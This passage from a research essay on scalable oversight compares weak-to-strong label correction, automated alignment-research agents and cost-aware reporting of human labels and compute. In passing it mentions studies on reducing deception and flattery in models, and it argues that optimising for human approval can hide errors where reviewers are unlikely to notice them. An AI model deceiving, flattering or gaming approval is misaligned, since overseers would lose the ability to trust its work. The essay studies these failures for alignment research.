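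The method combines the weak teacher's label with the strong model's leaning. Suppose the teacher is right 75% of the time and chooses response A, while the strong model gives B a 90% chance. The odds for B are 9 to 1 from the model and 1 to 3 from the teacher. Multiplying them gives 3 to 1, so the method changes the label to B. If the strong model has no leaning, the label stays the same. On the production data, Sonnet's leanings were too weak to correct many labels.

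Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out the relevant knowledge from Sonnet because they asked only for an immediate choice between A and B. Letting the model reason first might have produced stronger leanings toward one answer. The method may also have relied on quirks of the small models and the original dataset. One trial of one method can't distinguish these explanations, so it is weak evidence that the approach fails at scale. The trial does show that a high PGR on small models isn't enough to predict a gain on large ones.

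#### The follow-up

A later study had more success with transfer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks per problem. Their best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Methods optimised for a single benchmark did not generalise, so the variety of tests probably helped.

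The comparison with people was again unequal, although the costs were similar. Each of 28 researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method, so at $150 an hour, each proposal cost at most $1,200. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour cost $960, plus perhaps $225 for 150 half-hour training runs at $3 per processor-hour. But the agents could learn from the scores from about 150 attempts, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

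In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released version. Llama 2-Chat, by contrast, used over 1.4 million human comparisons. This difference doesn't show that labels have stopped mattering, because the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet chose its best data by running the same audit on more than 50 attempts. The audit therefore provided some of the feedback that would otherwise come from labels.

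All these agents had a score to improve. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research has no such score, and that human judgements of this research are often systematically wrong. Optimising for human approval would then concentrate the remaining errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them. On such tasks, two methods given the same number of human labels could learn the same mistakes.

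### What an experiment should report

A better experiment would vary labels and compute together. To illustrate what a small grid can reveal, the table gives the shortfall from perfect performance for each combination, starting from 10^8 units of compute. It uses the invented formula for the exchange rate, in which the shortfall is H^(−1/2) + C^(−1/4).

| Human labels | Starting compute | 10 times the compute | 100 times the compute |
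|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.013 |
| 40,000 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.008 |

With 10,000 labels, using ten times the compute helps almost as much as using four times the labels (0.016 against 0.015). With 2,500 labels, even a hundred times the compute doesn't make up for having a quarter of the labels (0.023 against 0.020). A single label-matched comparison would not show either result.

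Each grid also needs a baseline that uses the same compute in a simple way, such as sampling more responses, taking more votes from the judge or training a larger reward model. *Evolving Idea Graphs with Learnable Edits-and-Commits for Multi-Agent Scientific Ideation* (2026) shows how to do this fairly. Its system for generating research ideas used more inference than its rivals, so the researchers reran the rivals they could scale, giving each at least as much inference. Each rival used the extra inference to do more of its own kind of work, not just to pad out its answers.

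Testing two methods and a simple baseline at three label counts and three compute budgets requires training 27 models. Measuring each model's win rate to within three percentage points takes about 1,070 human labels, or 28,900 in all. At $0.67 each, those would cost about $19,400. The training labels may cost less. If each smaller set is part of the largest, 40,000 labels are enough for all the runs, but a method that selects its own questions needs new labels for every run, or 157,500 for nine runs. Researchers could save money by starting with a coarser grid and adding runs only where the curves are close together.

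Researchers should then plot performance against compute separately for each label count. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) recommend such curves for testing finished models, along with a clear description of how the model may use its budget. They found that newer models usually gained more from large budgets, so a test at one small budget can understate progress. Their token counts exclude tokens used by the judge that marks the answers. In value learning, the judge is often part of the method, so the total should include its tokens.

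The automated-researcher studies suggest also reporting how many times each team saw a score based on the test labels before choosing its final method. Testing that method once on a separate set of human labels would show how much of the gain remains.

Experimenters should report the counts of labels and processor-hours first, then convert them to dollars separately. Suppose a method saves 10,000 labels but needs 4,000 more processor-hours. At $0.67 per label and $1.75 per hour, it saves $6,700 on labels but adds $7,000 in processor costs, for a net loss of $300. A 20% rise in processor prices would increase the added cost to $8,400. If the task needs specialists at $10 per label, the method saves $100,000 on labels, far more than the added processor cost. Readers need the label count and processor-hours, not just the dollar total, to redo this calculation when prices change.
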